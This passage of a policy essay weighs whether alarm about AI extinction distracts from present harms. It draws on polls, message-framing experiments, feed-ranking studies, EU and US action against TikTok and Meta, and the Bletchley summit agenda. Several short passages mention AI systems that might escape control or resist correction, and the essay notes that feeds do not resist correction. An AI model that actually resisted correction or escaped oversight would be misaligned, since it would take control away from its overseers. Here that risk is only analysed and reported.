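In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, expecting AI to make humanity extinct made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. While 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 points out of the remaining 73). Allowing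 for rounding, these rates are practically the same.

Yet in a Fox News poll published the day before The Argument's poll began, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Only The Argument's poll made voters choose between issues, which helps explain the gap.

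People may rank AI low because they expect it to harm other people instead of them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then shift quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer from it.

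Low salience weakens both of the claims about public fear. If fear of extinction hardly affects how people vote, it can't be pushing many other issues out of their voting decisions or putting much pressure on lawmakers to pass strict rules. According to research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), political elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome when an issue has low salience. In that case, the executives and advocates who talk to lawmakers could matter more than the fears of millions of voters. However, The Argument's figures predate the September warnings, and salience may have risen since.

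### Testing messages against each other

Framing experiments, such as those by Hoes and Gilardi, assign people to messages at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the messages. Polls can't show what a message does to people, because those who have heard a lot about extinction may have sought out the topic.

A message can raise concern about AI without raising support for a law, or raise support without getting anyone to write to a politician. Hoes and Gilardi mainly measured beliefs about AI's dangers, so their results don't show which message makes people act.

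*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a blog post by a technology founder, describes a preregistered, randomised trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

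The order is striking, but the size of the effects is less clear. The highest score is exactly 100, which suggests a relative scale, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study did measure action, but we can't tell from that total which messages produced the signatures. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, planned eight conditions. If the trial used eight, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, two messages would need to differ by roughly six percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

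Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the post. Perhaps environmental harms did well because people can blame someone for them, such as a company planning a data centre that will push up local electricity bills. The post also compares the 300 or so people who joined an extinction protest in London with the 1,800 who signed a petition about a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This real-world evidence is weaker because travelling to a march takes far more effort than signing a petition, so the numbers would differ even if people cared equally about both causes.

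### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues had found a similar ranking in the United States, using a different method. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

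Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which is a little surprising because AI-assisted weapons could also lead to catastrophe. Some people who are unmoved by talk of extinction may respond to the same danger when it is presented as a national security issue.

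Forced choices rank messages clearly, but they don't measure persuasion. Everyone saw messages on a mixture of themes and there was no control group, so the ranking doesn't show whether any message would lead people to contact a representative. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could skew the average. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, mental health would have averaged zero, the midpoint of the scale, rather than falling below it.

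The paper is also campaign research, written by people at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations who say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand protection from AI's risks. They believe the danger of extinction is real, but argue that campaigners will get more protection against it by talking about something else. So the ranking shows which harms make good campaign material, and these may not be the most serious ones.

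The paper suggests three psychological reasons why the extinction framing performed poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that no one has directly shown that they apply here.

They argue more broadly that three years of prominent warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. As evidence they point to Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread about teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The warnings may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how much support for regulation there would have been without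 them. Fears about jobs are far more common, but people in the researchers' focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Sources disagree about how fear of losing control has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues say that polls have held steady at around 60%, and cite Seismic's five-country survey. According to the blog post, Seismic found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both can't be right if they refer to the same question, which is a reason to be careful with the post's summary of the British trial as well.

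Perhaps extinction does badly because people usually describe it in the abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment suggesting that vivid stories may highlight the danger effectively, particularly if they show how it could affect individual people. If so, a good story about a pathogen designed with AI might be more effective than a dull paragraph about redundancies. Trippenbach and colleagues found instead that theme mattered more than style, and that emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk. But a single-sentence message like theirs leaves little room for a story, so the two results may not conflict.

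### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure to arguments about extinction can change some people's minds, at least briefly. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

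About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

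| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people.

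The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the measured change would be too large. The survey had no questions about present harms or particular laws, so it can't show whether the newly worried cared less about fraud or wanted a pause.

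In a pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent about three minutes with educational material on AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and they can usually guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A randomised comparison would probably find a smaller effect.

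### Which fears lead to which rules

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, but which rules they prefer depends on the options pollsters offer. Support for a pause shows this most clearly. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the pause letter, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Anthropic's respondents picked three measures from a list, and 27% included slowing development for safety. A majority therefore supports a pause when asked about it alone, but many people choose a milder option when one is available.

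Legal liability is much more popular than slowing down when a survey offers both. It came first in Anthropic's survey, where 47% put it in their top three, followed by prioritising safety over growth (44%). Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%. Liability appeals to people with very different worries, because a court could make a company pay for a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's bad advice. It would be less useful against the risk of extinction, because liability applies only after the harm is done.

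Support for bans is less consistent. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. Those industries are already the most exposed to AI, so people may accept a ban where job losses seem real to them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38% wanted to prohibit AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, but 45% preferred requiring disclosure. Job loss is the most common fear about AI, but it hasn't led to general support for banning the technology.

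Licensing is the rule most relevant to the claim about concentrated control, but these results contain little about it. The closest is Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such a requirement isn't necessarily licensing, because a company may be able to release a model first and face an inspection later.

Respondents weren't randomly assigned messages before answering these questions, so we can't tell from their answers which fear led them to support which rule. Distrust may matter as much as fear. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a person who distrusts them might want strict rules without fearing extinction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how perceived risk and trust relate to support for soft and strong regulation,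 but a survey correlation can't establish which came first.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that fear of one harm can lead to rules that help prevent another. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots might bring about safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. Concern about present harms would then build support for work on future ones, which is almost the reverse of the distraction argument. The researchers admit this might not happen. Lawmakers could satisfy the public with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing about a system that escapes its makers' control.

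*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures support for rules more directly by asking respondents to compare pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals differ in whether their purpose is safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules apply nationally or internationally. These features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal. They could find, for instance, that people like safety rules much less when companies write them. But "safety against AI harms" covers everything from fraud to extinction, so the design can't show whether support comes from fear of fraud or fear of extinction.

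To find out which fears lead people to support which rules, researchers would have to assign each person to read about extinction, job loss, fraud or corporate power, then ask everyone about liability, bans, licensing and a pause. They would also have to mention the rules' drawbacks. Quinnipiac told its respondents that safety standards might slow AI development, and 86% still supported them. It didn't tell them that the largest companies might find the standards easiest to meet, which could change many answers because so few people trust those companies' leaders.

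## Recommender systems as a test case

Surveys can show whether people worry about a present harm, but dealing with it is up to regulators, courts and companies. Recommender systems are a good test of whether alarm about AGI holds these institutions back. Critics often name them among the neglected harms, and public records give the dates of efforts to regulate them. Large experiments on feeds also give some idea of how serious the harm is.

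### How a feed ranks posts

A social media app could show someone any of thousands of posts when they open it. Ranking software usually gives each post a score and sorts the posts by score. To calculate the score, it predicts how likely the person is to take various actions on the post, such as liking it or replying to it, based on what they and similar users did before. It then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set for that action and adds up the results.

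*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of user action, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Researchers call the use of such predictions to rank content engagement-based ranking.

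Suppose a company weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10, because replies keep conversations going.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25 |

The angry post ranks first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Nobody programmed the software to favour anger, and it may not measure anger. The order depends on the weights. The posts tie when a reply counts for about 3.3 likes, and the calm post ranks first if a reply counts for less.

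The user's reaction then affects the next round of predictions. If she replies to the angry post, the software may raise its estimate for similar posts from 0.02 to 0.03, which lifts their score to 0.35. Gizmodo's *Meta Increases Social Media Safety Restrictions for Minors as Legal Backlash Intensifies* gives the example of a self-conscious child who lingers on a video of dieting advice and then gets many more like it. The software counts lingering as interest, whether the child is enjoying the video or feeling worse as they watch.

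### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement or self-control, in a way they would object to if they understood it. Some definitions also require an intention to manipulate. Software has no such intention, but a company is harder to excuse if it keeps a ranking formula after learning how it affects users.

Persuasion works by giving people reasons they can examine and reject. Giving people what they want means serving a preference they would stand by on reflection. A feed that shows bicycle repairs to a keen cyclist gives her what she wants, and a post in that feed arguing for a new cycle lane tries to persuade her. If the feed learns that she can't look away from videos of crashes and shows her dozens a night, although she would rather sleep, it is closer to manipulating her.

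These are hard to tell apart in data because a click looks the same in every case. One approach is to compare people's revealed preferences (what their actions suggest they want) with their stated preferences (what they say they want). A gap between the two is a warning sign but doesn't prove manipulation, since plenty of people say they want to read about pension reform and then watch football without anyone manipulating them. The comparison can also miss manipulation that has changed people's stated preferences to match what the feed gives them.

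### What happens when researchers change the feed

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and were less active on the platforms. But the researchers, who published in 2023, detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters). A companion experiment on reshared posts also found no detectable effect on beliefs. These results were serious evidence against the view that ranking software was driving Americans apart.

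One possible explanation is that switching a ranked feed off doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this by switching ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people in the final sample had used the ranked feed, which is the default, before the study.

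The table shows the effect of changing feeds in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | P | Ranking switched off | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.024 | −1.6 | 0.230 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | 0.023 | +0.9 | 0.400 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.022 | −1.0 | 0.452 |
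| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | 0.009 | −0.8 | 0.612 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.025 | +0.2 | 0.855 |

Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved people's opinions to the right, but switching from ranked to chronological did not move them to the left. About three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Gauthier and colleagues think turning ranking off had no effect because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed.

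This weakens the Meta result as evidence that ranking is harmless, because most of its participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years. However, the effects on X were modest, with an index of all the questions about policy and current events rising by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither change of feed affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or life satisfaction. The people whose opinions moved had also chosen the chronological feed before the study, so they may differ from typical users. And a change of opinion needn't involve manipulation, since someone who reads more conservative posts and finds them convincing has been persuaded, even if X should have told them how it picked the posts.

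Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring manipulation, because they asked people what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed participants all the tweets in random order and asked questions about them.

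The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, so the average ranked political tweet was angrier than roughly three quarters of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers with a lower opinion of it. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the ranked timeline slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so on politics the ranking followed people's behavior at the expense of their stated preferences.

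The gap is real but small, and the study measured it at only one time and on one platform. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded, without replacing the whole ranking system. A language model scored each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. In the summer of 2024, participants used X normally for three days, then with the altered feed for seven.

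Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that pushed flagged posts far down the feed and 529 were in a trial that added more of them. Each trial had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts raised ratings by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American society, which makes it sound larger than two points on a 100-point scale. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had worn off by the final survey.

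The trials found no statistically significant change in how much people used X. If that held up, a company could make its feed less hostile with almost no harm to its business. But when flagged posts were moved down the feed, the share of posts that people reposted fell to 0.46%, from 0.74% in the control group, and the share they liked fell to 4.15%, from 4.96%. When flagged posts were more common, reposting roughly doubled. The sample was small enough that these differences could be chance, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would want to know whether they were real before changing its feed.

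All four teams studied the politics of adults, whereas the lawsuits and many of the regulators' complaints are about children who can't stop scrolling or who repeatedly see videos about self-harm. We therefore can't judge from these experiments how serious those harms are. Another concern is rabbit holes, in which a feed leads someone step by step to more extreme material. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube that found people often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions or links on other sites instead of through recommendations.

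### The record in Europe and America

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including their recommender systems. They can face fines of up to 6% of their annual global revenue. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*.

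The Commission took almost two years to reach its first result on addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It thought the app's screen-time tools did little to help because users could easily dismiss them. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features at issue.

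In the case most directly about ranking, the Commission accused TikTok on 6 November 2026 of drawing users into long runs of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They found that the "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). The findings are preliminary, and the company can still contest them.

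In the United States, 29 states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing features that addict children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors whose parents haven't consented. The first trial over a young person's own claim ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The jury awarded the plaintiff, a young woman, $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

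The states' case went to trial in August and settled within two weeks. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The guaranteed sum averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

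Most of the terms that Bansal and Hendrix (2026) describe in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* limit when and for how long teenagers can use the apps. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) mentions two that could apply to the ranking software. Users get the option of a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor gets wide access to Meta's information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more was needed to address the data practices behind the harm. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. Meta settled with two teenagers in late October as another test trial began, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social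 Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### Did alarm about AGI slow any of this down?

| Date | Alarm about AGI | Action on recommender systems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | | EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter, Hinton's departure, extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | | 29 states sue Meta |
| February 2024 | | EU opens its TikTok investigation |
| June–September 2024 | | New York and California restrict feeds for minors |
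| February–March 2026 | | EU finding on TikTok's design; Los Angeles verdict |
| July–August 2026 | | EU finding on Instagram and Facebook; Meta settles with the states |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown | European Commission proposes new rules on feeds for children |
| November 2026 | | EU finding on TikTok's rabbit holes |

In the year and a half after the alarm of 2023, the states filed their lawsuit, the EU opened its TikTok investigation and two large states passed laws, which suggests that the alarm didn't crowd out action on feeds. California's legislature passed both a feed law and a bill on catastrophic AI risks in the same session. Governor Newsom signed the first and vetoed the second nine days later. Public concern about the effects of social media doesn't seem to have faded either. In March 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026)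 described it as being at an all-time high.

Governments might still have done more without the alarm, so the years before 2023 are more informative. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and people soon complained that such feeds harmed politics and teenagers. Yet the EU didn't pass its law until 2022, and American states did little before then. Few people discussed extinction from AI in those years, so fear of it can't explain the longest delay.

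The alarm of September 2026 is too recent to provide much evidence either way. The Commission's November finding followed two and a half years of work on its investigative methods and would probably have come out without it. If the alarm has an effect, it will be that officials decide not to open some investigations in 2027.

Whether AGI draws attention away from recommender systems also depends on who handles the issue. Consumer-protection lawyers in state governments brought the case against Meta, and they would not have spent that time on runaway AI anyway. Juries consider only the case before them. Legislatures have limited time, but many politicians see feeds as a child-safety issue rather than an AI issue. That would shield feeds from competition with AGI, but it would not protect a harm that everyone labels "AI".

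For these reasons, the record on feeds is better evidence about feeds than about other present harms. Parents who have lost children make a powerful case to attorneys general of both parties. People wrongly rejected by a tenant-screening program may not know that software was involved, and they have no comparable movement behind them.

Critics can also fairly reply that most of the action has not targeted ranking, since time limits, age checks and bans leave the scoring formula unchanged. The EU's November 2026 finding came ten years after Twitter began ranking its feed. EU officials told reporters that it was the first time they had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no earlier enforcement action like it anywhere.

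### Other reasons for the delay

Free-speech law is an obvious one in the United States. A 1996 law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment limits what the government can tell them to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to present as a form of expression, but expressly left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Lawyers have therefore had to look for claims that don't depend on content. In the Los Angeles case they attacked the design of the apps, and Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the verdict vindicated this approach. A company can also agree to terms that a legislature couldn't enact, and some observers cited in Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for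 Kids* (2026) think that parts of the Meta settlement would be unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them.

A lack of data has slowed regulators and scientists. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation, while the other teams had to ask volunteers to install browser extensions or change their settings. The Commission obtained internal documents from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It also accused TikTok in October 2025 of not giving researchers proper access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

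Companies often have the evidence that outsiders lack. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, of changes meant to stop people from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld the changes from about 10% of its users to compare them with everyone else. Such a comparison could provide far better evidence of whether a feed harms people than a browser extension can, and the public might never have heard of it without the leak.

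Lobbying probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block California's feed law on free-speech grounds. In Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but died in the House, where Republican leaders said they were worried about censorship. Companies had lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups opposed it for their own reasons. In the EU, by contrast, enforcement against technology companies has drawn threats of American tariffs, according to PPC Land.

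None of these obstacles depends on fear of AGI, and the evidence for each is clearer than the evidence for any effect of that fear. Such fear could still have had a small additional effect. A senator's staff, for example, might have pushed harder for a House vote if they hadn't also been preparing for hearings on superintelligence, but nobody has shown that this happened.

### Engagement as the wrong goal

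Some people who fear extinction see recommender systems as an early example of the danger. The best known is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In his view, feeds have a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that leaves out something people care about. The designers want satisfied users but can't measure satisfaction directly, so they tell the software to maximise engagement, and it finds ways to do so that don't satisfy users. He thinks a much more capable system with a badly chosen goal would do the same, with far worse results.

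Milli and colleagues' results fit this account well, because participants would rather not have seen the ranked political tweets. The remedies that regulators want also fit it. The Commission has asked TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. The law it proposed in September 2026 would bar platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone.

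In the earlier example, suppose the company also predicts the probability that the user would say she wants more posts like this one, and gives that answer a weight of 1. If the probability is 0.6 for the calm post and 0.4 for the angry one, their scores become 0.75 and 0.65, and the calm post now ranks first.

A better goal for a recommender system can still have flaws. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline of the tweets that participants said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

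Russell's more worrying claim, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is that software rewarded for clicks can get more clicks by changing people than by serving them, since people with more extreme views are easier to predict. Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed changed whom people followed and what they thought, but they didn't test whether it made anyone more predictable. The four-step procedure scores each post on its own and doesn't plan how to change the user. It could still change people by accident, and software that optimises for months of future use would gain more from changing them.

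If Russell is right, work on one problem should help with the other. In at least one case, concern about future systems has led to funding for the study of a present harm. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded to make advanced AI safe, paid for Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter.

Many AI ethics researchers would object to the word "misspecified". For shareholders, engagement may be the right goal, because it sells advertisements. A Commission official said the TikTok case was "addressing a business model", which implies a commercial problem rather than a technical error. If the official is right, better ways to measure what users want will change little until a law or a lawsuit makes companies use them.

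Recommender systems are also a poor comparison for AGI when it comes to control. Engineers can change the weights in a ranking formula whenever their employer wants, and the software does nothing to stop them. People who fear extinction mainly worry about systems that would resist such a change. Feeds are good evidence that companies will build systems around the wrong goals and keep them running for years, but very little evidence that the systems will resist correction.

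## What governments, legislatures and funders took up

Alarm about AGI had little chance to distract the state lawyers who sued Meta, because they would not have worked on runaway AI anyway. Other present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss, are handled by institutions that also deal with extinction risk. AI summit organisers, technology committee members and the staff of a foundation's AI programme all have to divide their attention between the two.

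### How an institution runs out of room

A bill needs hearing time, staff who can draft it and a leader willing to call in favours for it, so a legislature can neglect a harm that its members still care about.

Officials often lack expertise more than they lack time. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials in American counties, towns and cities for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Officials in that position depend on whoever offers to explain the subject, so a handful of advisers can decide which dangers they hear about. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more broadly that the stories people tell about AI risk shape what institutions put on their agendas, fund and regulate.

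In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner distinguish between specialised bodies, which can work on many issues in parallel, and top leaders, who deal with only a few at a time. If they are right, alarm about AGI is most likely to crowd out other issues in a prime minister's office or on the floor of a legislature, and least likely to do so in an agency that only enforces housing law.

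Alarm about AI can also help other issues. The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows, short periods when leaders want to act on a problem and advocates rush in with proposals they wrote years earlier. If talk of extinction frightens a president into asking for an order on AI, the officials who draft it can add a chapter on discrimination by landlords, which might never have justified a presidential order by itself. Adding a chapter to an order already under way is much easier than starting a new one.

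### Bletchley and the summits after it

The best evidence of crowding out comes from the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight roundtables. Four were about risks, and three of those dealt with extreme risks: help with biological and cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, crime, online safety and global inequality.

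The summaries are less alarmist than the agenda. The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. The group on society applied the word "existential" to the threat to democracy and civil rights, and asked governments to apply existing laws on matters such as privacy and liability. The group on national policy wanted action on existing as well as emerging risks.

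More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations had called the UK AI summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. According to Computer Weekly, they objected to its focus on speculative future risks and to the exclusion of workers. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the summit pushed long-term risks to the forefront, but considered it a substantive contribution to global governance.

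The British government had explained its choice beforehand, saying that other international processes and national laws were better places to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. This makes some sense, because a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders, while a biased benefits system usually affects only one country. But it answers the critics only if those processes and laws did deal with these problems.

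In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that prominent initiatives such as Bletchley and the G7's Hiroshima process have concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe, while researchers have documented a much wider range of harms. They call this a "visibility gap". They reviewed 167 papers to show the range, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

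The paper codes only academic papers, however, and not the agendas or texts of the initiatives it criticises, so its claim about what those initiatives cover is unmeasured. Bletchley's programme supports the claim for that summit, but the texts of the Hiroshima process would still need to be coded. A gap between the research and the initiatives also doesn't show that alarm about extinction narrowed the agenda. No government had held a summit like Bletchley before 2023, and without the alarm there might have been no roundtable on democracy and rights.

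The summits' emphasis changed quickly. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name and chose five themes, including the future of work and AI in the public interest. Safety fell mostly under "trust". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Jobs and inclusion therefore gained space as extreme risks lost it, as we would expect if the two compete for places on a fixed agenda.

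The same change brought much less attention to present harms inside governments. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Enthusiasm for growth and national competition had pushed aside concern about bias and much of the concern about losing control, so fear of extinction can't explain why bias was left out.

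### Biden's order and Congress

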